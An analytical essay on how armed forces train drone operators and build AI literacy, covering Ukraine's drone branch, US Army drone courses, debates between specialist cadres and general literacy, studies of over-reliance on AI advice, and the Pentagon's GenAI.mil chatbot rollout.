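The small drones used in Ukraine since 2022 cost far less than a Predator, so an armed force can accept losing many of them. Many attack drones fly only once, and the operator ends the flight by crashing the drone into a target. How often an operator completes a mission now matters more than the number of accidents per flight hour.

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. According to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, the branch has 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and is credited with 35% of the enemy targets hit.

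These figures don't prove that a separate branch makes operators 14 times as effective. The armed forces include cooks, clerks and mechanics who don't carry out attacks, and a specialist branch may get the best pilots, the best drones and the most valuable targets. In June 2026, for example, Ukraine concentrated its best drone units on the supply lines to Crimea (Korshak, 2026, *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks*). A fair test would compare the branch with infantry drone teams that had similar equipment and targets. Still, a commander can make better use of a few excellent pilots if they are not scattered among hundreds of units.

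Ukrainian operators specialise without a long initial course. RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту* reports that training lasts from two weeks to five or six. A recruit can learn to fly a drone in days but needs weeks of practice for combat tasks.

The difference between experienced and novice operators is especially large with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which operators fly by watching live video from the aircraft. In *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators*, Kryzhanivska (2026) writes that experienced Ukrainian operators routinely reach targets 15 to 25 km away, while a novice may struggle to fly the same type of drone a few kilometres. She does not report a controlled comparison, but the gap is wide enough to matter even if the exact distances vary.

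Experience matters partly because of radio jamming. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian trainer described operators and jammers constantly adapting to each other and exploiting brief weaknesses. An operator who has learned only the controls will not know which of last month's methods have stopped working. Knowledge of current methods goes out of date quickly, unlike the physics a nuclear operator learns, so FPV pilots need frequent practice and recent information from the front.

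### The US Army's drone battalion

In November 2025 the US Army told an airborne infantry unit in Europe to study dedicated drone forces, including Ukraine's, and test how an American one might work. The unit of about 600 members became the Unmanned Assault Battalion. Sampson (2026), in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*, reported in August that the battalion would return to its infantry role after an exercise ending in September.

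Army leaders said they had always intended the battalion to be temporary. They wanted drones at every level of the Army, down to the squad, rather than concentrated in one unit (Sampson, 2026, *As experimental drone battalion ends*). Some worried members of Congress asked how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine.

The closure is weak evidence that the specialist battalion performed badly. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* (2026) reported tension between General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, and senior officers who had supported the battalion. The Army could also have kept the battalion while giving drones to squads, much as it has both artillery units and infantry with mortars.

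Some Army leaders had already questioned whether squads could manage drones. In October 2025, a leader of the 25th Infantry Division said its squads and smaller teams would not have any (Seck, 2025, *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*). The division had found that a unit could handle only so many unmanned systems. Watching a screen takes a soldier's attention off the surrounding ground, and somebody has to carry every drone's batteries and spare parts.

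### Basic skills for everyone, longer courses for a few

The Army now introduces every recruit to drones during basic training. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army UAS and Launched Effects Summit Concludes at Fort Rucker* compared this to learning to use chemical protective gear and said soldiers must learn both to use drones and to defend against them. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment's "new basics" also cover ground robots, according to Stassis (2026) in *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*.

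The Army also trains tactical drone specialists (job code 15X). Their course lasts 15 weeks, six fewer than the older operators' course, even though they learn to assemble and repair drones as well as fly them. Nieberg reports that they train on many models, with an emphasis on large ones, and that instructors revise the material for every class. The aim is to produce soldiers who can quickly learn to use an unfamiliar drone. This is closer to teaching how drones work in general than to drilling the procedures for one aircraft.

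By the end of August 2026 the course had produced 250 graduates, and the Army expected to reach 770 by the end of the year, still fewer than one specialist for every 500 active-duty soldiers. Recruiters had no trouble finding volunteers, so the school's capacity was the more immediate constraint. To train operators faster, the Army sends some soldiers to a master trainer course and has them teach others in their own units, much as Joseph Duckworth's instrument instructors did in 1943. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* quotes an official who wanted "the maximum number of operators they can at any given time".

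The shortage extends beyond the Army. In October 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was looking for about 100 drone pilots from all the services for a competition. *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the unit also wanted to create a permanent register of operators. The register would help commanders find skilled people whose job titles do not mention drones.

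The robotics technicians are a much smaller group with stricter entry requirements. In *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, Lawrence (2026) describes a selection process with interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. The first ten warrant officers then spent 19 weeks learning to write code, connect robots in networks, and use drones, ground vehicles and electronic warfare equipment. Fletcher adds that students must build drones that navigate without GPS or radio signals.

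Flying is only a small part of the technicians' work. The programme's founder, Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, told Lawrence that brigades and higher headquarters did not understand how to fit robots into their operations. The technicians will advise commanders at those levels, so they need to understand tactics as well as machines. Special Forces' training chief similarly argued in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) that the Army needs more than drone pilots and mechanics.

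### What simpler controls changed

Many small drones have a flight computer that keeps them level and holds their position when the operator lets go of the controls. The operator chooses where the drone should go, and the computer adjusts the motors many times a second. This has opened some tasks to ordinary soldiers, but other tasks have not become much easier:

| Task | Who can do it | What the person still has to know |
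|---|---|---|
| Look over a nearby hill with a stabilised drone | Most soldiers, after brief training | Battery life, weather limits and how to avoid revealing their position |
| Correct artillery fire using drone video | Infantry and fire-support soldiers, after a course | How to judge where shells landed and report the correction |
| Land a Shadow | An operator without a pilot's training | How to set up the system and what to do if it fails |
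| Fly an FPV drone 20 km through jamming | An experienced operator | How the signal behaves and how the enemy is jamming it |
| Adapt drones to a new mission or threat | A robotics technician | Software, electronics, radio links and tactics |

At Fort Rucker in Alabama, the U.S. Army uses a simulator with drone video to teach infantry and fire-support soldiers to correct artillery fire. The drone extends an existing skill by giving soldiers a better view, but they still need to know how to call for fire. The U.S. Army's *Fort Rucker’s Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training* reports that the same course later increased its practical engagements from 5 to 12, after students and the Army asked for more advanced instruction.

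The Army is developing a universal controller for different drones. Soldiers would not have to learn a new set of buttons for each model, but they would still need to learn about each drone's limits. Two aircraft with identical controls might differ greatly in how they respond to wind, cold or a lost signal.

Spreading drones more widely also creates work that no squad can do alone. Drones, helicopters and artillery shells may need the same airspace at the same time, and a squad cannot see what its neighbours are about to launch. The U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* reports that almost every panel whose units had used unmanned aircraft named airspace management as a problem. As more soldiers learn to fly drones, the Army needs more people at higher headquarters who can keep those drones out of each other's way.

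## The argument over who must understand military AI, 2018 to 2026

The US Army now gives every recruit some drone instruction and trains a few soldiers for much longer. Since 2018, officers and scholars have argued over whether to prepare people for AI in the same way. This argument is harder to settle than the one about drones, because "military AI" can mean software inside a single weapon or a chatbot on every staff officer's computer. The writers disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

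### The case for a cadre

In 2018 two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, asked in War on the Rocks who would be the Admiral Rickover of naval AI. No single officer answered to the Chief of Naval Operations for getting AI into the fleet, and the Navy's AI projects were small and losing money to older programmes. McLemore and Jimenez wanted the Navy to appoint one leader who knew both AI and operations and had authority over the programme's structure, training and people. Rickover had drawn part of his power from the Atomic Energy Commission, and they hoped the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center could give a naval AI leader similar backing. They also proposed an AI cadre whose members would receive special pay and faster promotion.

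McLemore and Jimenez had a more modest plan for operators. Sailors would learn basic AI theory and then their own system, as nuclear sailors do with reactors, and the course would stress "rejecting blind trust of algorithms". McLemore and Jimenez did not expect this to turn operators into AI experts, but they thought operators needed more than fixed procedures because they would have to understand an AI weapon well enough to decide whether to shut it down. Shutting it down in a confused situation might be the best way to avoid killing civilians or friendly forces, but it could be the more dangerous choice in the middle of a fight.

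In *Can Warfighters Remain the Masters of AI?*, published by War on the Rocks, retired naval officers Harrison Schramm and Jeff Kline called for deeper education. They wanted sailors "educated to become its masters" rather than "trained as its servants". By a master they meant someone with operational experience and enough knowledge of statistics, programming and data analysis to turn AI research into decisions in combat. The Navy was losing such people. Far fewer officers eligible for command were taking the Naval Postgraduate School's course in operations analysis, which applies mathematics to military problems, and no naval aviator had graduated in the subject since 2014.

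Schramm and Kline blamed the promotion system. An officer's own community often treated time spent on advanced study as "dead time" or considered the officer unpromotable. Officers who pursued engineering after the 1899 merger had faced much the same problem. Schramm and Kline proposed that the Navy have a board choose promising officers for technical education instead of filling quotas based on existing staff jobs.

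Their historical examples only partly support their case. They cite the dedicated schools the Navy opened for nuclear power and Aegis, but concede that AI does not need the physical safeguards that reactors and powerful radars do, and think existing universities and naval schools could teach it. They also cite the night Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942, when Admiral Norman Scott was not aboard the ship with the best radar and the Americans became confused about which ships were friendly. Scott would have needed to know which ship had the better radar and why that mattered at night. Nobody needs an advanced degree to learn that, so the example supports giving commanders basic literacy.

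### The case for general literacy

Horowitz and Kahn (2020), in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, were mainly concerned with the military leaders, senior officials and congressional staff who decide which AI systems to fund, buy and use, but who might never operate one. Most have no technical training. Horowitz and Kahn argue that without basic knowledge of AI, they will not know what questions to ask and may be overconfident about what it can do. They may also think of AI as a "widget" that a force can simply add to existing equipment.

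Horowitz and Kahn object to relying on specialists mainly because experts "won't be everywhere at once". They would put at least one person with AI expertise on every senior leader's staff, but they expect this to become inadequate as more decisions involve AI. They think leaders themselves should know what algorithms can and cannot do, how they fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, how an enemy can corrupt their training data, and how automation bias works. They suggest teaching this through wargames, short courses and some elementary coding.

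In *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to the rest of the force. They argue that nearly everyone in the armed forces will need some literacy in AI and data, although they accept that an air force can be effective without everyone knowing how to fly. They had watched the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps test software that finds targets in images. A classifier trained only on tanks in the desert is likely to misidentify a tank partly covered in snow. The operator needs to know this, and so do the staff who collect new images and the commander who decides how much control to give the software.

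The exercise in one corps is good evidence that a targeting team needs literacy at several levels. It is weaker evidence that "nearly everyone" needs literacy, because that depends on how many jobs will eventually involve AI, which the exercise cannot show. Pfaff and colleagues also recommend a technology corps, so they see literacy as an addition to specialists.

An October 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute went further, arguing that almost every service member should have a "conceptual and technical understanding" of AI. It argues that no company can deliver a finished tool that changes how a staff thinks. The staff has to adjust both the tool and how its members work together, so one or two attached specialists would not be enough.

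The article cites steam, aviation, electronics and nuclear power as earlier cases in which the Navy needed large training programmes. All four are good precedents for in-house training, but steam and nuclear power are poor precedents for training almost everyone. The 1899 merger established the principle that every naval officer should be an engineer in some sense, but the law did not specify how much engineering they had to know. Naval Reactors has trained only about 2,200 operators a year. The article also presents the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of too much confidence in the computer, although Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing.

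McLemore and Jimenez wanted operators to learn the basics, while Pfaff and colleagues wanted a specialist corps. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree mainly about how many people will have to judge an AI system's output, and how much those people need to know to do it well.

### AI as the new electricity

Supporters of broad training often compare AI with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its largest benefits when people redesign other things around it. Factories gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own.

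*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies this idea to armed forces. Electricity brought them searchlights, faster gun firing, telephones, radio and eventually radar, along with factories that could produce far more weapons. It did not bring the electric weapons that inventors and journalists of the late nineteenth century expected, which could destroy whole armies. Each of these uses required its own changes in equipment and organisation, so the full benefit took decades. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar path, and conclude that a force needs to widen its base of knowledge, not only deepen the knowledge of a few experts.

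Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia around the First World War. Russia had skilled specialists in electric mines, and its submarines were close to British standards. But it lacked a strong electrical industry and enough trained people to equip the whole army with modern communications. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could intercept detailed Russian orders. This suggests that a small pool of experts can sustain a submarine fleet but cannot spread a technology through an entire force, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they cannot generalise far from one comparison.

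The history of electricity supports having many specialists throughout a force more than it supports teaching every user how the technology works. In 1877 a writer in *Nature* declared that every ambitious soldier or sailor "must be something of an electrician", but armies came to rely heavily on specialists. The corps that Britain created in 1942 to maintain and repair electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members by May 1945. For AI, Ding and Dafoe themselves recommend a wide base of engineers who can adapt general models to particular military tasks.

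*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) proposes that the Air Force create a career field for AI engineers and place them in operational and support units. In a hypothetical example, an engineer automates a fighter squadron's schedules, then builds a tool that calculates how much fuel each aircraft needs when a tanker moves unexpectedly. The engineer also looks for ways pilots might misuse the tool and first tries it on flights where a mistake would do little harm. A senior leader who understood technology, operations and purchasing would stay in post for six to ten years to spread successful ideas. The plan thus combines wide adoption with a long tenure similar to Rickover's. The squadron example explains the engineer's job but doesn't show that it would improve a real unit.

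### The argument from instrument flying

Joe Chapa bases his model for AI education on how pilots learn to rely on their instruments in cloud. This would mean teaching people both to accept an AI system's answer when it contradicts their instincts and to check that answer against other evidence.

The model usefully treats under-reliance as a danger too. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. The flight manual tells them to watch closely but stay "out of the loop". Kahn argues that the main risk of military AI lies in how people use it, and that armed forces can manage this risk better than most organisations because they control their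 users' training and procedures.

But a catapult launch is much the same task every time, so the Navy can measure whether the computer does it better. Few uses of AI are so regular. In a 2021 book chapter that Sweeney cites, Chapa and three other officers argued that in the near future people would outperform machines at tasks above a certain level of complexity. They did not define complexity, and the level changes as AI improves, so an operator could not use it to decide when to override a system.

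Checking is also harder with AI than in a cockpit. A pilot can compare a gyroscope with a magnetic compass, which works on a different principle and fails for different reasons. An officer who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's summary has less protection, because both may have learned from similar text and make the same mistake. Reading some of the original reports would be a better check. Chapa's analogy therefore works best where the user has an independent source and time to consult it.

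### Comparing the analogies

Six features help to show where each analogy holds:

| Question | Naval reactor | Flight instruments | Electricity | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay in one place? | Yes | Yes, the cockpit | No | A weapon's classifier may; a chatbot does not |
| Is its behaviour specified? | Yes, closely | Yes, with known errors | Yes | Only partly, and performance can fall on unfamiliar inputs |
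| How fast does it change? | Slowly | Slowly | The supply slowly, its uses faster | Often, with new data or a new model |
| Who designs it? | Naval Reactors | Mostly manufacturers | Mostly civilian industry | Mostly companies and universities |
| How many people use it directly? | A small crew | Every pilot | Nearly everyone | One crew, or nearly everyone |
| What can one error cost? | A radiation accident and access to foreign ports | An aircraft and its crew | Usually a local failure, sometimes a life | Anything from a bad memo to many deaths |

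The first and fifth questions matter most in deciding who needs training. If only one crew sees an AI system's output, trained specialists can operate it for everyone else, as reactor operators do. This cannot work for a chatbot that thousands of staff officers consult separately, because specialists would not see most of its answers.

What to teach operators depends on how fully a technology's behaviour is specified and how fast it changes. A nuclear operator can spend a year learning physics that will remain true for a career. The user of an AI system may need less theory but more frequent updates about the system's current faults. Electricity is a misleading comparison, even though nearly everyone uses it, because a lamp does not give its user answers that might be wrong.

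It matters who designs the technology because training can reveal faults that a force has no power to fix. Rickover could order a redesign, but McLemore and Jimenez expected private companies to keep leading AI innovation. Their AI leader would therefore have had Rickover's authority over people without the same control over the technology. Purchasing contracts might provide some of that control, for example by requiring the company to announce changes and correct faults.

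The harm an error could do helps determine how much training is worthwhile. The reactor analogy is strongest for AI that can fire a weapon, where one mistake can kill many people and a small crew can receive long training. It is weak for software that drafts routine letters. No single analogy covers both uses, and none of the older technologies combines AI's unpredictable behaviour with its speed of change.

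### Demystification

Horowitz and Kahn want the workings and risks of algorithms "demystified" for officials who do not consider themselves good with technology. Demystifying a tool means teaching users enough about it that they neither fear it nor overestimate what it can do. This teaching could focus on removing fear, removing awe or explaining how the tool fails, and each has a different effect.

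An officer who fears AI may reject good advice. Practice on harmless tasks can reduce the fear, but the officer may then accept more of the system's answers, right or wrong. An officer in awe of AI may accept bad advice, but a warning that the system makes mistakes may lead that officer to reject more answers, including good ones. Peters and Scharlau tested such a warning with people who classified images using AI advice that the researchers deliberately made worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

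Knowing how a system fails is more useful to an officer than reassurance or a general warning, and neither can replace it, because the officer needs to know which answers to doubt, such as a classifier's labels in snow. Reducing fear is still worthwhile, since an officer who refuses to use a tool gains nothing from knowing its faults.

Critics of short courses object that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn feared overconfidence among officials with no knowledge, while the research that Kahn and colleagues cited in 2024 placed the danger slightly later, once people have a little familiarity with a technology. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that AI-literate users overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Both fears may be justified, since a beginner might believe an exaggerated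 sales pitch and a graduate of a short course might overestimate their ability to spot mistakes.

This is a reason to change the course rather than abandon it. An instructor could plant errors in an AI system's answers, ask officers to find them and then show them how many they missed. Bryan and colleagues' exercise for overconfident private pilots had the same purpose, but they never tested it, and an AI version would need testing too.

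### Does it help to know how a language model works?

Many AI courses start by explaining that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. This helps users understand that a fluent answer may be false, and that a question that leaves out important facts may get a vague or unsuitable reply. But the model produces correct and incorrect answers by the same process, so users can't tell whether a particular answer is correct just by knowing how the process works.

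The image classifier is easier to reason about than a general chatbot. A user who knows that the classifier's training pictures came from the desert can predict trouble in snow, but chatbot users seldom know so precisely what the training covered.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short explanation of ChatGPT on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, while others read a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. All then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

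| | Short introduction | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Made the correct choice to accept or reject | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The bottom row follows from the other two because right and wrong recommendations were equally common. The small drop in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance, but the rise in rejecting right ones was statistically significant. Students who read the full explanation felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. The study was small, and the longer text took only about three and a half minutes more to read, so the results are weak evidence of what a proper course would do.

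A two-hour workshop, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models work and fail, and had them practise checking answers and rewriting questions. Two days later, these pupils and a control group used a chatbot on six science problems. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed.

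Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge did not reliably predict how well they did, so asking graduates how much they learned may be a poor way to evaluate an AI course.

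The study included 116 pupils, but the researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so it is unclear which helped. The pupils learned, in part, to notice a fault in the question, which they could do without predicting anything about the model. An officer could use the same skill to notice that a request for a supply plan omits the state of the roads. The skill would help less if the request was complete but the model got the answer wrong.

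### Pfaff's argument for fit

A user can learn a system's typical errors only if someone can establish the right answers. Anthony Pfaff, who led the 2023 War College study, argues that this is often impossible when AI helps to make plans. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether an object is a tank is a puzzle, so operators can check the answer later and retrain the classifier. What the enemy will do next is closer to a mystery. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false pattern in the data can succeed.

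Pfaff therefore proposes judging how well the people, software, data and procedures work together in a particular environment. He calls this "fit". Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, illustrates it with enemy armoured vehicles that have spread out in a way that suits neither attack nor defence:

- **Representational fit** is how well the system shows the staff what is happening. It should draw attention to the odd formation without burying them in detail or hiding its uncertainty.
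- **Inferential fit** is how well the system helps them explain it. The vehicles might be part of a feint, or might be protecting air defences nearby. The staff can look for radio signals or supply trucks that would support one explanation over the other.
- **Output and adaptive fit** is how well this leads to a timely decision, and how readily the staff and software change their view when new evidence arrives.

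The staff would score these measures in every planning cycle and treat a decline as a warning that the system no longer suited the situation, even if its average accuracy had been high in earlier tests.

Pfaff also repeats a claim by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is a real risk, but high reliability still prevents many errors. An unchecked aid that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 cases. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes ten, so its operator would have to catch nine of them, without rejecting any correct answers, to match the unchecked aid. The less reliable aid would be safer only if its operators were extraordinarily vigilant or its mistakes did much less harm.

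The proposal's larger weakness is that Pfaff does not test whether teams with better fit make better decisions. Some of the measures depend on users' own judgement, so a staff that shared a mistaken view of the enemy might find the software's explanation clear and plausible because it agreed with them. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision before carrying it out, so he relies heavily on feedback, but in a short battle that feedback may come too late.

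Pfaff's approach requires users to question the system's output, notice when it no longer matches the situation, and correct it. He suggests that AI literacy may become an ethical duty, and that armed forces will have to decide what counts as "good-enough literacy" before they use these systems. He also sees a problem in holding commanders responsible for what they should have known. A strict standard might discourage them from using systems they cannot fully understand, but a looser one might let them blame the software for their own failures.

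Judging the whole team makes the choice between a specialist cadre and general literacy less absolute, because different people can supply different knowledge. A data specialist might watch for changes in the model's performance while an intelligence officer judges whether its explanation makes sense for this enemy. But each has to know enough about the other's work to recognise a warning sign and speak up. Aboard *Vincennes*, the experienced air-warfare adviser did not look at the display showing the correct altitude, because reading it was somebody else's job.

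## How armed forces train everyone and specialists in AI, 2020 to 2026

Most official plans for AI training call for both a group of specialists and some instruction for everyone else. They sort people into tiers by the work each will do with AI and keep the most skilled tiers small. The plans differ mainly in how they treat the bottom tier, the ordinary users, who will see most of an AI system's answers.

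### Seven kinds of worker

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and national defence. Its workforce model appears in the Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, a set of proposals from a group that advises the Pentagon. The model has seven types of worker:

| Type | Job | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | Leads design, oversees testing and explains technical matters to leaders | Education and experience equal to a doctorate |
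| AI developer | Prepares data, trains models and looks for local uses | Roughly an associate's or bachelor's degree |
| Deployment specialist | Installs and maintains systems and manages their data | A technical certificate |
| End user | Uses AI in daily work | Normal training on the system |
| Tactical leader | Works out what a unit needs from AI and supervises its use | Left open |
| Strategic leader | Sets goals and manages the careers of experts | Left open |
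| Support worker | Buys systems, recruits specialists or gives legal advice | Left open |

The commission mainly argued that an AI workforce needs far more than highly educated experts. It wanted many developers because they need less schooling than experts, so the government could train its own instead of relying on a few universities and companies. It compared deployment specialists to mechanics and expected that users would normally go to them for technical help.

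The model is weakest in its treatment of end users, a category that included intelligence analysts and F-35 pilots. The commission thought most of them would need "little to no AI specific expertise". Tactical leaders, but not users, had to understand where a system's errors come from. This could work for AI built into equipment that somebody else tests and monitors, but it fails when an analyst is the only person who reads the system's answer.

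By early 2020 the commission had gone further, recommending that "many if not most" end users learn the limits of AI, how to use it ethically and how to manage its data, according to *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2020).

### Who has to learn

In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI. The law listed nine topics, including software coding, bias and AI's weaknesses. It covered people in "relevant occupation fields" but let the Pentagon decide which fields qualified.

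Williams, an Air Force major, thought every officer should learn about AI. In its existing AI strategy, the Pentagon had promised staff access to training but did not require anyone to take it. Williams wanted AI taught at the schools officers attend from before they are commissioned until they become generals. Ernest King's 1919 plan also had naval officers return to school at intervals. Repeated schooling suits a changing technology better than one long course, although officers may go years between schools while the software changes every few months. Williams also cited Major General Mick Ryan of the Australian Army, who recommended a similar basic education in AI.

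The Department of Defense (2020) delivered its AI Education Strategy later that year. It called for both "world class AI practitioners" and targeted training across the whole workforce to build general literacy, but the training was slow to follow. According to Cruickshank (2023), in *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, the Pentagon had a category, "Embed AI", for workers who maintain AI systems in 2023, but apparently no course for them.

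### Many users and few experts

Cruickshank, a researcher at West Point, proposed a five-tier model in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a Pentagon-sponsored journal. Each higher tier requires more skill and has exponentially fewer people, because the cost of training a person rises steeply with skill and, according to Cruickshank, few encounters with an AI system require a specialist.

Users, the largest tier, must be able to operate their own system and notice when it malfunctions. Cruickshank proposes training them when their unit receives new equipment, because each system fails in its own way. Leaders and equipment buyers need to recognise which problems suit AI and judge what contractors offer, but they do no technical work. Existing staff and war colleges could teach them.

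Technicians keep the systems working by adjusting models and checking them against new data. The Army's course for technicians covers programming, cloud computing and basic changes to models, and graduates then practise these skills on a tour. Members of the fourth tier, whom Cruickshank calls functionaries, do harder maintenance and build quick tools for their unit's problems. The Army was sending some junior officers to take master's degrees for this work and then serve a tour at its AI centre. The experts at the top work on AI full time and often need the highest degrees.

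The model does not include a rate at which the numbers should fall from one tier to the next. If each tier has *a* times fewer people than the one below, and training each person costs *b* times as much, the tier's total cost is *b*/*a* times that of the tier below. A higher tier therefore costs less in total than the one below it only if *a* is larger than *b*.

Even a very short course uses a lot of working time when everyone takes it. One hour of training for three million people adds up to three million hours, or about 1,500 working years at 2,000 hours a year. That is enough time for 750 officers to complete a two-year master's degree.

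Cruickshank would train more technicians before training more experts. Experts in uniform would rarely meet a problem that needed their skills, so those skills would fade. Nuclear operators keep their skills because they run a reactor every day. Cruickshank suggests that AI experts serve in the reserves, so they can keep practising in their civilian jobs.

He compares the tiers to military medicine, in which every soldier learns first aid, medics do more, and surgeons treat the worst cases. But a soldier can usually see that someone is bleeding and call a medic, whereas an AI system's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. Technicians and experts can't help with an error that the user never notices, so the AI tiers depend more on their least trained people than the medical tiers do.

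### GenAI.mil opens

On 9 December 2025 a pop-up on Pentagon computers read "I want YOU to use AI". It linked to GenAI.mil, a portal where about three million service members and civilian staff could use a commercial chatbot for unclassified work. The first chatbot was Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

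Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told all staff to learn the department's AI system and start using it in their daily work at once. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes this instruction and adds that live and recorded training for each chatbot is free. The Pentagon thus told staff to use the system but left the training optional, much as its earlier AI strategy had done. DefenseScoop, a news site, reported that some of these staff might never have used a chatbot before.

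The Pentagon's launch announcement described the training as a way to "build confidence in using AI" and help staff make full use of it. Confidence alone doesn't help anyone recognise a wrong answer. The software also reminds users to double-check its output, according to Joint Base San Antonio, but Peters and Scharlau's experiment with image classifiers suggests that a general warning like this helps little by itself.

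The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. It sets a more demanding aim for training, which should prepare people to judge when to rely on a system and should reduce automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding. It also doesn't specify how long the training should last or how to test whether it worked, so under a generous reading, a general course on chatbots could satisfy it.

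The services have also added their own training. A Navy memo described by AFCEA, a defence technology association, lists free courses that range from the "basic proficiency that all personnel should have" to advanced technical skills. In March 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, the Air Force was presenting plans for generative AI training tailored to different jobs (Hawkins (2025), in *Tailoring generative AI*). Training tailored to jobs is closer to what the declaration describes, since a contracting officer and a mechanic need to watch for different errors.

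Staff also want to learn. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a practical session in Oklahoma that attracted more people than the room could hold. A Google executive told the centre that people could not learn to work with AI "from a slide deck". Google has a commercial interest in more people using Gemini, but the French school workshop, which included practice, gives the executive's claim some support.

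The hardest questions at the workshop were about agents, assistants that users can set up for a particular task by describing it in plain English. Pentagon staff had created 100,000 of them by April 2026. Under the commission's model, developers with up to a bachelor's degree built AI tools, and users needed only normal training. A user who builds an agent to sort maintenance requests is doing a small part of the developer's job. If colleagues rely on that agent, its faults affect them too, and the user may not know to test it on old requests first, as a developer would.

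### What the usage figures measure

Officials have reported the portal's growth in different ways:

| Date | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | 1 million different users since the launch | Air Force Life Cycle Management Center |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million users since the launch, about 500,000 of them using it nearly every day | Harper |
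| The same week | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

The last two figures conflict, because the number of users in one week can't be larger than the number since the launch. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports a statement by James Mazol, a senior research official, that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the weekly figure to a top Pentagon official. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, because the Pentagon had already given the same number on 31 August, before many people had tried ChatGPT or Grok on the portal. The two officials may also have counted users differently.

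By Mazol's count, about 57% of the workforce had tried the portal and about 17% used it nearly every day. This was a very rapid expansion, since only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. But many people used the portal only occasionally. The May figures from CDO Magazine (2026) work out to about 44 prompts per user in the five and a half months since the launch, or roughly two a week. Since some people used it daily, many others must have averaged fewer than two.

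None of these figures shows how many people took the training or whether they used the chatbot well. An officer who sends it ten prompts a day is counted the same way whether they catch its mistakes or copy them into reports. In early 2026 DefenseScoop described the Pentagon as largely unwilling to discuss how staff were really using the portal. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk that further adoption would depend more on training and leadership than on technology. That is probably true, but adoption figures would still not show how well people use the tools.

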